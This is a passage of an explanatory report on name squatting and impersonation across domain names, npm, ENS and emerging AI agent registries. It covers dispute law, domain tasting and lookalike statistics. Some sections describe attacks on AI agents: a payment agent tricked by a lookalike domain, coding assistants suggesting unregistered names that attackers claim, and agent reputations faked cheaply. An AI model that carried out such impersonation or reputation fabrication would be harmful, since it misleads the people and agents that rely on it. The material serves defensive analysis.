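# Squatting and impersonation in agent registries: lessons from domain names, npm and ENS

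## What a naming system does and how names are abused

An agent registry is a public directory of AI agents. It gives each agent a name and records who holds that name, so that people and other software can find the agent, hand it work or pay it. Squatting is registering a name because someone else will want it, or because customers will expect to find someone else under it. Impersonation is presenting a name or a listing as if it belonged to another party. Both have a long history. They affected internet domain names, the packages of JavaScript code that programmers share on npm, and the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives Ethereum blockchain accounts readable names, before reaching agent registries in 2025 and 2026.

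### Registry, namespace and resolution

*DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024), the glossary of the Domain Name System (DNS), defines a naming system as one that associates names with data. The registry is the service that records who holds each name and what the name points to. A namespace is the set of names that one registry can hand out, or a reserved part of that set. Resolution turns a name into the address, key, file or wallet it stands for.

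Verisign runs the registry for names ending in .com. A buyer (the registrant) usually orders a name such as example.com through a registrar, which passes the request on to Verisign. A browser then resolves the name into the network address of a server. By Hoffman and Fujiwara's strict definition, the holder of a domain also acts as a registry, because the holder controls the records for the names under it. The holder of example.com can therefore create paypal.example.com without asking Verisign or PayPal.

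On npm, the package react-native is in a flat namespace that all publishers share. A name such as @somescope/somepackagename is in a scope, where only one user or organisation can publish. When a developer types a package name, the npm program resolves it to a file of code, which it downloads and installs. A one-letter typo can therefore put a stranger's code on the developer's machine.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It uses agent names such as `ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com`, which contain a software version followed by a domain name. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues certificates and enters the registration in a log that nobody can rewrite. Ordinary DNS resolves the name.

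Agent names often depend on older registries in this way. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, has its own registry. The MCP documentation gives io.github.alice/weather-server as an example of a name that the GitHub user alice may publish under after logging in to GitHub. The record for that name might point to an npm package. Anyone who takes over alice's GitHub account or the package controls what the agent name delivers.

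### Why agents need names

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can "plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments", for example by phoning a business or ordering from a website. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists agents that work unattended for hours, write code, manage email and shop. Chan, Wei and colleagues distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, memory, tools and history. Two instances of the same software can act for different principals, meaning the people or organisations they represent, so the software's name is not enough to identify whom one is dealing with.

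Agents can easily find each other inside one company's platform. Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, point out that a Claude agent can find other Claude agents by name and a ChatGPT agent can find other ChatGPT agents, but neither has a built-in way to find the other kind. They conclude that agents need names on the internet and that DNS should supply them. They work for Verisign, which has an interest in DNS being chosen, but agents need names whichever registry wins. They also estimate that a lookup of an agent's name must return about 1,026 bytes, which fits in a single DNS reply and covers an address, a list of capabilities, a protocol and the means to check a certificate.

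Delegation makes naming harder because an agent may look for another agent it has never dealt with. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) gives "Find agents that can approve invoices" as a query that a naming scheme should support. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a developer describes an agent in a file called an Agent Card, but the protocol does not establish who the agent is.

When software pays whatever address a lookup returns, a wrong result can send money to the wrong recipient. ZeroFox, a security company, estimates that x402, a payment system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had handled around 165 million transactions across roughly 69,000 active agents by April 2026.

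### What a name can prove

Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a lookalike domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. The most common kind of certificate proves only that somebody controls the domain, so the payment agent does not detect that the domain isn't the supplier's.

People tend to confuse three claims about a name. The first is control, meaning that the holder can change what the name points to. A registry can test this automatically, for instance by asking the applicant to place a code in the domain's records. The second is backing, meaning that a person or company answers for the name. Chan and colleagues' remedy for missing backing is identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car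 to a person. The third is conduct, which can change while the other two stay fixed, and which can be judged only from a record of past dealings or an outside inspection. In another case from the ANS proposal, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. The certificate stays valid, although the code is no longer what the auditors saw.

Most of the new infrastructure checks only who controls a name. The Model Context Protocol registry checks that a publisher owns the GitHub account or domain in its server's name, which doesn't establish who the publisher is. It leaves code scanning to npm and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. The ANS proposal makes binding to a legal entity optional and leaves the scoring of conduct to outsiders. In October 2026 the IETF approved a working group on naming agents. The charter in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026)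 excludes identity management and trust evaluation from the group's initial phase.

Outside inspection is not a reliable remedy either. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without doing the checks it advertised. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, because the sites that most needed a seal to appear trustworthy were more likely to seek one.

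### Zooko's triangle and first come, first served

In 2001 Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, a developer of peer-to-peer software, argued in *Names* that no namespace can be human-readable, decentralised and secure all at once. A decentralised namespace has no central authority in control. The essay defines a namespace as secure if an attacker cannot force a lookup to return a value that is incorrect under a universal policy of name ownership.

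DNS gives up decentralisation, since everyone has to trust the authority at the top. A namespace in which anyone may repoint any name gives up security. A system that gives up readability can name a file by its cryptographic hash, a long fingerprint computed from the contents. Anyone can recompute the hash to check that the file matches its name, but nobody can remember it. Wilcox-O'Hearn preferred to keep such names and have a program on the user's own computer translate them into private nicknames. Nobody could advertise a nickname on a billboard, however, because it would work only for the user who had it.

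The essay states that it offers no proof and invites counterexamples, provided the challenger first states the policy that decides who owns a name. Aaron Swartz offered a blockchain registry as a counterexample. *IPFS and Friends* (2021) summarises his argument that anybody can register, the name can be anything, and a ledger that nobody can alter keeps each name unique. Finch (2012) challenged the triangle differently, arguing that centralised systems were never secure because a central authority can reassign a name, which is itself an attack on the link between name and holder. Whether that objection succeeds depends on the ownership policy, because if the policy allows reassignment, the name correctly points to the new holder.

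The same clause determines how the triangle applies to squatting. Swartz's registry needs an ownership rule that a program can apply without outside judgement, and the obvious one is first come, first served, which gives a free name to whoever asks for it first. If a stranger registers a bank's name under that rule, the stranger owns it and a lookup that returns the stranger's account is correct, so the ledger protects the squatter while remaining secure in Wilcox-O'Hearn's sense.

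First come, first served is easy to run because the registry doesn't have to assess evidence or competing claims. It also rewards people who act quickly and guess which names others will want. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) notes that readable names are scarce and so have a market value, whereas hashes are almost unlimited in number. It also cites a 2015 count from Namecoin, an early blockchain registry, in which only 28 of around 120,000 registered names were not squatted and held human-readable content.

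Reserving part of the namespace reduces competition to register names first. npm tells users that with a scope they do not need to worry about someone taking a package name before they do. Users still compete for scope names.

### The forms of abuse

The table defines the terms for abuse. It also defines residual trust, which several kinds of abuse exploit, and defensive registration, which is a response to abuse.

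| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Squatting | Registering a name because somebody else will want it, or because others will look for that party under it | A stranger takes a bank's name in a new agent registry before the bank arrives |
| Typosquatting | Squatting on a misspelling or near copy of a known name | paypa1, with the digit 1 for the letter l |
| Impersonation | Presenting a name or listing as if it belonged to another party | An unrelated developer lists a "support agent" with an airline's name and logo |
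| Hallucinated name | A name that a language model produces for something that does not exist | A chatbot sends an employee to a benefits website that the employer never built |
| Residual trust | Trust that links, users or software still place in a name after its owner has changed | A charity lets its domain lapse, and old links now lead to the buyer's casino |
| Defensive registration | An owner's registration of lookalikes of its own name so that nobody else can use them | A shop buys the misspelt version of its address and forwards visitors |
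| Whitewashing | Dropping an identifier with a bad record and starting again under a new one | A seller with twenty complaints opens a fresh account |
| Sybil identities | Many identities run by one party that pass for independent parties | One operator's 500 accounts all praise the same agent |
| Reputation laundering | Gaining trust from a record one did not earn, by buying, inheriting, faking or borrowing it | A buyer takes over a well-reviewed agent and uses its ratings to sell something else |

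The forms overlap, and none of them requires malicious code. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* (2026) describes 23 plugins on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents, that used the registry's own official scopes but belonged to unrelated accounts. The borrowed scope was a risk whatever the plugins did. With hallucinated names, the demand for the squatted name comes from a model's mistake. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a coding assistant that generates a plausible but unregistered web address, which an attacker can then register. As for laundering, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) finds that a single feedback record is enough to fabricate an agent's reputation on three blockchains, at a cost of $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum.

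Whitewashing depends on what kind of identifier the registry issues. A persistent identifier, such as a company's registration number, stays with one party over time, and that party cannot easily replace it. The holder of a disposable identifier, such as a free email address, can easily drop it and get another. An identifier can look persistent and still be disposable. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* calls for an agent's identifier to survive a move from one host to another, so that audit logs stay valid. This requirement is sensible, but it does not stop the operator from starting another agent under another identifier. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes protocol identity from economic identity. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on Ethereum, provides only protocol identity, because the token that represents an agent lasts but the party behind it may sell or abandon the token.

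### Counting the names one edit away

We can estimate how many lookalikes a name has by counting every name that a single typing error can produce. For example, paypal has six characters and no doubled letters, and the count allows the 26 letters and ten digits.

- Deleting one character gives 6 names.
- Swapping two neighbours gives 5.
- Replacing one character with any of the 35 others gives 6 × 35 = 210.
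- Inserting a character in any of the 7 gaps gives 7 × 36 = 252 strings, but 6 of them are repeats (a second p before or after the first p yields the same ppaypal), which leaves 246.

The total is 467. For a name of *n* characters with no doubled letters, the same steps give

$$n + (n-1) + 35n + (36(n+1) - n) = 72n + 35$$

so each extra character adds 72 lookalikes. A ten-character name has 755 and a fifteen-character name 1,115. A doubled letter, as in google, removes two. Domain names also allow hyphens, though not at either end, which brings paypal to 476. Two errors instead of one take the count to around 100,000.

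The number of possible names grows much faster when an attacker adds words to the original name. Each word can go before or after the name, with or without a hyphen, so a list of *W* words gives about 4*W* names. A list of 1,000 words (login, support, refund, agent) gives 4,000, and putting two words in a row after the name gives a million. Length is hardly a constraint, since a domain label can have up to 63 characters and paypal uses six. The same number of names is possible again under .net, .org and each of the other endings.

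Defensive registration cannot keep pace with this. At $10 a name, the 467 would cost PayPal $4,670 a year under one ending, and an attacker needs only a name that PayPal missed. A registry can instead refuse to register lookalikes. Under npm's *new package moniker rules*, nobody can publish reactnative or react_native, because each matches the existing react-native once punctuation is removed. That rule stops the hyphen tricks but none of the 467, which all differ from paypal in their letters or digits. A stricter rule against every name one edit away would still allow paypal-support, which contains no misspelling. It would also block legitimate packages such as the widely used preact, which is one insertion away from react.

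## Domain names: squatters, dispute rules and lookalikes, 1994 to 2026

### Trademarks for ransom

The .com registry at first gave each name to whoever asked for it first, and people soon used this to take company names. In 1994 the journalist Joshua Quittner asked InterNIC, the office that then assigned domain names, whether he could register mcdonalds.com. He described the exchange in *Wired*, and Elon University keeps extracts from the article. Scott Williamson, who supervised registration, told him that researching every request would take a staff of 20, that trademark problems were the requester's responsibility, and that no rule prevented him from registering the name. Quittner had it about two weeks later. By May 1994, only a third of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had registered an obvious version of their names. According to Behlendorf (1996), whose own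 name was on the registration, McDonald's got its name back by giving a New York high school a fast internet line.

Some squatters registered names to sell them to trademark owners, as in *Panavision International, L.P. v. Toeppen* (1998), a federal appeals ruling from the Ninth Circuit. Network Solutions, which then ran .com, charged $100 for a name and did not determine whether the applicant had a right to it. The applicant only had to promise that the name infringed nobody's rights. Dennis Toeppen registered panavision.com, put up photographs of the town of Pana, Illinois, and asked the camera company Panavision for $13,000. When Panavision refused, he registered its other trademark as panaflex.com and put up a page with the single word "Hello". He also held names matching over 100 other marks. At $100 each, those names cost him over $10,000, so one sale at the Panavision price would have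 roughly paid for them all.

Panavision sued under a 1995 law against diluting famous trademarks, because no law dealt specifically with domain names. The 1995 law covered only commercial use, and Toeppen argued, with support from earlier rulings, that merely registering a name was not commercial use. The judges ruled against him because his business was selling the marks back to their owners. They also rejected his premise that a domain name is only an address, since customers often guess that a company's domain is its name. Even after the ruling, a squatter who registered a name and silently waited for an offer might not be making commercial use of it, and a small firm whose mark wasn't famous had no claim under the dilution law.

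The Senate Judiciary Committee's report *The Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act* (1999) lists further cases. A small Canadian company wanted $50,000 for its shareholder, $50,000 for an internet charity and a lifetime supply of soccer equipment in exchange for umbro.com. A London computer club used a program to reserve four-letter .com names in alphabetical order, and had over 75,000 names when Network Solutions stopped it. Other squatters sought visitors who were looking for well-known companies. A child who typed dosney.com instead of disney.com was shown pornography, and wwwcarpoint.com received people who left out the dot after "www" when trying to reach Microsoft's car-buying service. The holder of attphonecard.com pretended to sell calling cards and asked for credit card numbers.

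### The two answers of 1999

Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act later that year. The Ninth Circuit's *15.33 Anti-Cybersquatting (15 U.S.C. § 1125(d))*, guidance for judges instructing juries, lists what a trademark owner must prove: that the defendant registered, trafficked in or used a domain name, that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the owner's protected mark, and that the defendant intended in bad faith to profit from the mark. Registering a name is now enough to meet the first requirement, so Toeppen's main argument is no longer available. The Senate committee's bill listed signs of bad faith, such as offering to sell a name one has never used, giving false contact details, and collecting names that match many companies' marks. It also listed points in the defendant's favour, including having a personal name that matches the domain and having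 previously done honest business under it.

A plaintiff can choose a fixed sum per domain name instead of proving its losses, and the US Code sets the range at $1,000 to $100,000. In *Verizon California Inc. et al v. OnlineNic Inc*, a federal court considered a $33.15 million default judgment against the registrar OnlineNIC, which had not defended the case. The award was $50,000 for each of 663 violations. OnlineNIC then asked for a jury to set the damages, and the court found that it had no right to one. If nobody can find the holder of a name, the trademark owner can sue the name itself, but can win only the name and no money.

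A lawsuit needs a court with power over the defendant, which is awkward when the squatter lives in another country. The other answer avoids this by using contracts. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, adopted a dispute policy in August 1999 for .com, .net and .org. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), or UDRP, is part of the agreement between a registrar and its customer, so anyone who registers a name accepts it in advance. The complainant must prove three things to a panel of one or three people:

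- the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights;
- the holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name;
- the holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner for more than it cost is evidence of bad faith. So is registering it to keep the owner out, if the holder has done this repeatedly. Toeppen would have met both tests. A holder can defend a name by showing that they ran an honest business under it before the dispute, that they are commonly known by it, or that they make noncommercial or fair use of it, such as for criticism. The trademark owner must show bad faith both at registration and in use, whereas the American act requires only one of bad-faith registration, trafficking or use.

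The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, hears the most of these cases. It charges $1,500 for a complaint about one to five names before a single panelist, and $4,000 for three panelists. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Dispute Masterclass Episode 3*, a lawyer's guide, gives the typical time from filing to decision as about two months. For $4,000, WIPO will decide a small case in one month. If the complainant wins, the registrar waits ten business days so that the loser can go to court, then transfers the name.

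WIPO handled a record 6,282 disputes in 2025, slightly more than the 6,192 of 2023 and the 6,168 of 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO and Forum, another large provider, together produced 8,236 decisions. At WIPO, panels denied 5% of complaints, the parties settled 15% before a decision, and the rest ended in a transfer or a cancellation. The low share of denials doesn't show whether panels favour trademark owners. Owners bring only the cases that seem worth the fee, which would produce a high success rate even if panels were fair. But complainants also choose the provider, which gives providers a commercial reason to be popular with them.

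### What a UDRP complaint cannot do

A UDRP panel can order a name cancelled or transferred to the complainant, but it cannot fine the squatter or award damages. The complainant pays the fee even after winning, unless the holder asked for a three-person panel, in which case the two sides split it. A squatter who loses the case loses only the cost of the registration, about $15, and can register another lookalike the same day. The complainant has spent at least a hundred times as much and must renew a transferred name every year to keep it.

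Filing fees are large for heavily targeted brands. *The Guardians of Name Street* (Adjibi, Avgeditis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Philip Morris International paid between $1.046 million and $2.788 million for 696 WIPO complaints, depending on how many panelists sat. It puts Lego's fees for 1,104 complaints at over $4.459 million, or about $4,040 a complaint, which implies three panelists nearly every time. With single panelists, the same filings would have cost about $1.7 million.

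Two months is also slow compared with fraud. In one of the 2025 cases WIPO highlights, a domain holder nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. In another, the holder broke into an email conversation and continued it from a lookalike address, posing as an employee. A transfer order prevents further attempts from the same name, but it wouldn't have recovered the $800,000 if the diversion had succeeded.

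### Domain tasting and the price of a trial

For several years, a refund rule let squatters test for free which names would earn money. A registrar could delete a new name within five days, the "add grace period", and get a full refund. Speculators registered names in bulk, measured their visitors and advertising income, and returned almost all of them. GNSO's *PDP*, a page from the ICANN council that makes policy for endings such as .com, dates wider concern about this practice, known as "domain tasting", to 2006 and 2007.

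By June 2008, tasting accounted for most new .com registrations. Registrars added 15,738,292 .com names that month and deleted them within five days, while .com gained 2,122,794 net new names, according to an analysis on an ICANN (2009) mailing list. The deleted names made up about 88% of that month's .com registrations.

ICANN's remedy was to charge registrars for deletions above a monthly allowance of 50 names or 10% of their net new registrations, whichever was greater. Each extra deletion cost $0.20 from July 2008, and from April 2009 most registries charged at least $6.75, the full price of a .org name. A registrar that registered 1,000 names in a month and deleted 300 would have had 700 net new names and 70 free deletions. It would have paid $46 for the other 230 at the first rate and $1,552.50 at $6.75 each. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the number of deletions at each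 price.

| Month | Charge per excess deletion | Deletions, all endings | Deletions, .com |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | none | 17,668,750 | 15,738,292 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 | 2,483,953 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 | 37,519 |

The total fell by 84% in the first month of the 20-cent charge, and by 99.7% overall. Such a small charge worked because tasters deleted nearly every name they registered. If a taster keeps one name in a hundred, each name it keeps must cover the cost of 99 deletions, which is about $20 at 20 cents each and about $668 at $6.75. Few misspelled names earn that much from advertisements.

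This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but other details support the explanation. The registries for .mobi and .asia started the higher charge a month late, and deletions there rose in April 2009 while those in .com collapsed. eWeek reported that the .org registry had introduced a 5-cent fee in 2007, which applied only to registrars that deleted more than 90% of what they registered. In June 2008 .org had 35,052 deletions, while .net, which had no such fee, had 1,860,164. Without a count for .org from before its fee, that gap is only suggestive. ICANN (2011) credited the 99.7% fall to the policy of April 2009, though most of the fall came with the 20-cent charge nine months earlier.

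The charges ended mass trials of domain names but did not affect squatters who had already chosen a name and were willing to pay for a year's registration.

### Lookalikes beyond the typing error

Misspelled domain names catch people who mistype an address. Much of the abuse now relies on links that victims click, so the name needs to look right.

One method replaces a character with one that looks similar. In capital0ne.com a zero replaces the letter o, which an attentive reader might notice. Domain names can also contain characters from other alphabets, and the Greek letter omicron looks the same as a Latin o on most screens. Researchers call such names homographs or homoglyphs. Another method, bitsquatting, exploits faulty hardware. The letter r is 01110010 in binary and the digit 2 is 00110010, so a single wrong bit in a computer's memory can turn microsoft.com into mic2osoft.com.

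Combosquatting adds a word to a brand name without changing its spelling, as in login-facebook.com. Benjamin, Bayer and colleagues stress in *Shielding Brands* that the correct spelling makes such names hard for users to check. Companies also use such names themselves, so a customer who sees a correctly spelled brand next to a plausible word has no reliable way to tell who registered the name.

The broadest recent measurement, *Squatspotting* by Wung, Kranig and colleagues, covers all of these methods. The team took the 1,000 most popular domains and dropped those shorter than six characters, leaving 721. They generated lookalikes of each and searched for them in 3.3 billion records of domain lookups and certificates from September 2024. Because they could not list every combosquat, they looked for brand names inside domains already on record. They found 2,305,556 lookalikes that led to a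 network address, then visited each one, compared screenshots and sorted the names by apparent purpose.

Almost half of the names (48%) returned no web page. Another 24% were parked, showing advertisements, an offer to sell the name or a registrar's placeholder page. About 16% pointed to private addresses unreachable from the public internet, and 10% were real sites with no connection to the brand, such as amazon-rainforest-tours.org. Only 5,739 names, or 0.25%, were malicious, and most of these hosted pages that tricked visitors into giving up personal information. Combosquats were the most common type of malicious name.

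Wung and colleagues conclude that most squatting is a grey business run for profit. That seems right for the parked names, but their 0.25% figure for malicious sites probably understates fraud. Their test starts from Google's Safe Browsing list, so it finds only sites already reported and sites on servers linked to them. A fraudster who only sends email from a lookalike address needs no website, so that domain would be among the 48% that returned no page. Even the low figure comes to about eight known malicious sites for each popular domain at one point in time. The total is also not far below the 8,236 UDRP decisions that WIPO and Forum issued in all of 2025 for trademark owners worldwide.

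### What the largest companies register for themselves

Adjibi and colleagues studied defensive registration. They started with the domains of the 2023 Fortune 500 and generated every variant they could define under 383 domain endings open to the public, which gave 146,397,537 candidate names. Somebody had registered 402,934 of them.

To decide which of those belonged to the company itself, they checked, in order, whether the lookalike used the company's own name servers, whether it used a subsidiary's, whether the public ownership record named the company or an affiliate, and whether the contact email in the record used a company domain. By these tests, 447 of the 500 companies held 19,523 lookalikes, or 4.84% of the registered ones. The table shows an example of each type for the bank Capital One. Some names count under more than one type.

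| Type of lookalike | Example | Candidates | Registered by anyone | Held by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | capitaline.com | 125,779,498 | 367,375 | 7,710 |
| Similar characters | capital0ne.com | 20,100,606 | 1,601 | 224 |
| One flipped bit | capitanone.com | 6,343,246 | 49,113 | 671 |
| Abbreviation | conef.com | 394,107 | 18,167 | 332 |
| Words from the company's full name | capitalonefinancialcorp.com | 278,058 | 4,352 | 1,728 |
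| Same name, other ending | capitalone.net | 191,500 | 22,969 | 8,782 |
| Stock ticker | cof.com | 155,498 | 22,348 | 615 |
| Same sound | capitalwon.com | 78,515 | 1,407 | 33 |

Companies mostly protect their exact name under other domain endings, where they hold 38% of the registered names, compared with only 2% of the registered typing errors. The remaining registered names do not all belong to squatters, since an unrelated firm can easily share a short abbreviation or ticker. The company column is also incomplete. Adjibi and colleagues left out wal-mart.com, which Walmart very probably owns, because the owner was hidden in the registration record and outside firms ran the servers.

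The number of lookalikes each company held varied widely. Almost 200 companies held fewer than ten, and the team found none for 53. The popularity of a company's domain was the best predictor of how many it held. Registrars that also sell brand protection, chiefly MarkMonitor and CSC, handled 99% of the names.

The team then tested whether these companies buy the right names, using lookup counts from October 2020 to December 2023 from an American internet provider serving over 40 million devices. For the typical customer of each of six protection firms, the names that customer held drew between 78% and 94% of the lookups. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison group contained only lookalikes that were available to register, so lookups of names that squatters already held do not count against the firms.

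One name that differed by a single character from blackrock.com, the investment company's address, received 95,480,075 lookups and stayed unregistered for the full 1,187 days of the study. Adjibi and colleagues included it in their list of the 15 most looked-up unregistered names, along with lookalikes of Best Buy (164,885 lookups), Wells Fargo (49,858) and Bank of America. The median price of a name on the list was $14.99. They published only the genuine domains, so that nobody could use the list to find lookalikes to register.

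They argue that people probably caused this traffic, because automated scanners would produce an even flow and the lookups they tested came unevenly. That test covered only the five names on the list with a history of malicious use, and a misconfigured program can also send requests unevenly. The BlackRock lookalike averaged about 95,000 lookups a day on the days it received any, which seems too many for typing errors and more like a mistake in some company's software. The other 14 names received about 577,000 lookups in total over the whole period. Human error is a more believable explanation for that number, which is still large enough to be useful to a thief, who needs only one careless customer or stray email.

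They mainly recommend buying names according to measured traffic. They trained models to imitate each protection firm's choices and applied them to the 53 companies without any lookalikes. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the lookups, the best score was 0.73 for how regularly people looked a name up and 0.54 for the volume of lookups. Expert guesses therefore capture only part of what users do, which a provider's logs record directly. Attackers can buy similar logs from commercial services, so whoever checks the logs first has the advantage.

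Adjibi and colleagues left out combosquatting because the number of possible names is unlimited, so they could not list every candidate to check against registrations. The omission is reasonable but large, and it limits the study to the part of the problem that a company could in principle solve by buying every name. Protection firms do buy combosquats, but an attacker can choose a word they haven't covered. Benjamin and colleagues used a list of 179 words common in phishing, such as "secure" and "support", and found 36,027 protective registrations for 370 brands that phishers often target. Among the four largest firms, combosquats were the most common type, with about 14,400 names.

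ICANN also gives trademark owners a head start when it adds a new domain ending. During the "sunrise" phase, which lasts at least 30 or 60 days depending on the registry's choice, only they can register names. For the next 90 days, the registry must warn anyone who tries to register a listed trademark, and the trademark owner learns of it if the person goes ahead. Benjamin and colleagues checked how protection firms used these two phases for 13 prominent brands. The phases accounted for 68.2% of protective registrations where the registry granted sunrise applications as they came in, compared with 31.3% where it collected applications and auctioned the contested names at the end. Apple registered names such as icloud.cam during the sunrise for .cam, but did not register applehome.cam until June 2022, over five and a half years after that phase opened.

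### Expired names and the trust they keep

ICANN limits a domain registration to ten years at a time, so every holder eventually has to renew or lose the name. According to Adjibi and colleagues, an expired name can stay in the registry's files for a 45-day grace period. It then passes through a redemption period and a deletion stage, which usually take 30 to 35 days together. After that anyone can register it, so a holder who misses the renewal has about eleven weeks to notice.

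The next buyer of an expired domain gets the exact name and the trust people still place in it. The buyer receives mail sent to the old addresses, including password-reset messages for any outside accounts that former employees opened with them. The buyer can also get a valid certificate for the domain. An expired name is harder to defend against than a lookalike because the name is genuine, so searching for near copies won't find it and training people to check spelling doesn't help.

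The dispute rules help only some former owners. A charity without trademark rights has no basis for a complaint under the UDRP or a claim under the American act. Even if the charity's donors are confused, a buyer who started an honest business under the name before hearing of any dispute has a defence under the UDRP. For most organisations, the practical protection is to keep renewing any name they have ever used for email or logins, long after the project behind it has ended. Lapsed .eth names on Ethereum carry the same risk, as do agent names that depend on a domain.

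Protective registrations can also lapse. Benjamin and colleagues warn that a company must monitor the expiry date of every lookalike it buys or risk losing it, which is laborious for large portfolios. Lookalikes can still receive many lookups after their registrations lapse. Of the 15 unregistered names with the most lookups that Adjibi and colleagues found, malicious operators had already used five. Some of the lookups may therefore have come from old phishing links, or from infected computers still trying to reach their controller, and anyone could have registered the names for $15 and received that traffic.

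### Hidden owners after 2018

For most of this period, a squatter's holdings were public. Anyone could use WHOIS, a lookup service run by registries and registrars, to find the name and contact details of a domain's holder. In 1999 a witness showed the Senate committee a list of one squatter's names, from Coca-Cola to Volvo. The list was incomplete only because Network Solutions displayed no more than the first 50 records for each holder.

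When the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, registrars responded by removing owners' details from public WHOIS records. Individuals no longer had to publish a home address or pay for a service that hid it, but investigators lost their simplest way to identify owners. Wung and colleagues found WHOIS records for fewer than half of their lookalikes, and many of those records were private, so they sorted the names by server instead. Adjibi and colleagues had to match owner names against ten years of filings with the US securities regulator, and estimated that about 490 names probably belonged to Fortune 500 companies but could not be attributed with confidence. They still identified almost three quarters of the protective registrations from the organisation field, which many large companies continue to fill in and squatters have good reason to leave blank.

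Redaction also weakens the 1999 rules. Both the American act and the UDRP treat a pattern of registering other people's trademarks as evidence of bad faith, but a trademark owner can hardly show a pattern without knowing which names belong to the same person.

A UDRP complaint reveals who owns a domain, even one registered through a privacy service. WIPO obtains the registrant's identity from the registrar and passes it to the complainant, who may then amend the complaint. *WIPO’s new fee structure creates privacy disclosure risk for domain registrants*, an analysis by the law firm Revera, describes a side effect of the fees that WIPO announced in March 2026. If the complainant withdraws before WIPO formally notifies the registrant, WIPO now keeps $100 for a case of up to five names, down from $500. A company can therefore pay $100 to identify a suspected squatter, or to find out who runs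 a website that criticises it.

### Lookalikes of AI brands in 2026

AI companies have become targets in the same way. The .ai ending belongs to Anguilla, a Caribbean territory, and in 2025 it ranked third among country-code endings for disputes at WIPO, behind Colombia's .co and Australia's .au. WIPO reports one case in which the complainant's trademark included ".AI". The domain holder's choice of .ai persuaded the panel that the holder had targeted the brand rather than picked the words for their ordinary meaning. UDRP panels usually give the ending little weight, but a company whose ending is part of its brand has a somewhat stronger claim than the owner of an ordinary .com.

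*186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks* (Jungco, November 2026) reported that Island, a maker of web browsers for businesses, had found 186 domains resembling those of AI products. Some led to ClickFix pages, which display a fake error or security check and tell visitors to paste a command into their computer. The command installs malware, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the browser. Other domains installed software that takes over the browser, or redirected visitors' searches.

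Registering 186 domains at $15 each costs about $2,790. WIPO charges $2,000 for a complaint about six to ten names. Recovering all 186 would therefore take at least 19 complaints and $38,000, even if one trademark owner could claim every name and one person held them all.

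## Reputation when a new identity costs nothing: the theory of 1999 to 2005

A dishonest seller who can get a new name cheaply can shed a bad reputation as easily as a squatter replaces a lost domain name. Between 1999 and 2005, economists and computer scientists worked out how this affects trust among strangers, with eBay, online games and file-sharing networks in mind.

### A game among strangers

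The standard model comes from Friedman and Resnick (2001). *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* mentions a 1998 press report about a woman who joined an online support group with a made-up story about an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found her out, she moved to another, and then to a third, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS. In a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, a similar impostor left members so wary that they agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

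In each period, the model pairs M players at random. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma once, with both players choosing at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player in the left-hand column.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | -1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, -1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but two cooperators get a point each and two defectors get nothing. At the end of each period a share α of the players leaves, for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrives. A player therefore stays for 1/α periods on average, or ten periods if α is 0.1.

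Each player sees the opponent's identifier and a complete public record of its behavior. Before any period, a player can swap identifiers for free, and nobody can tell that player from a genuine newcomer. Friedman and Resnick measure success by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

The public record matters because strangers rarely meet twice. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), compare private memory with shared reputations in a nearly identical game. When players remember only their own past opponents, cooperation among 100 players holds only if they value the next round at least 99.5% as much as the current one, compared with 50% when reputations are shared.

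### Punishing the offender

If nobody can change identifiers, players can follow a simple rule. They cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, but defect once against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period. The offender clears the record by cooperating while being punished.

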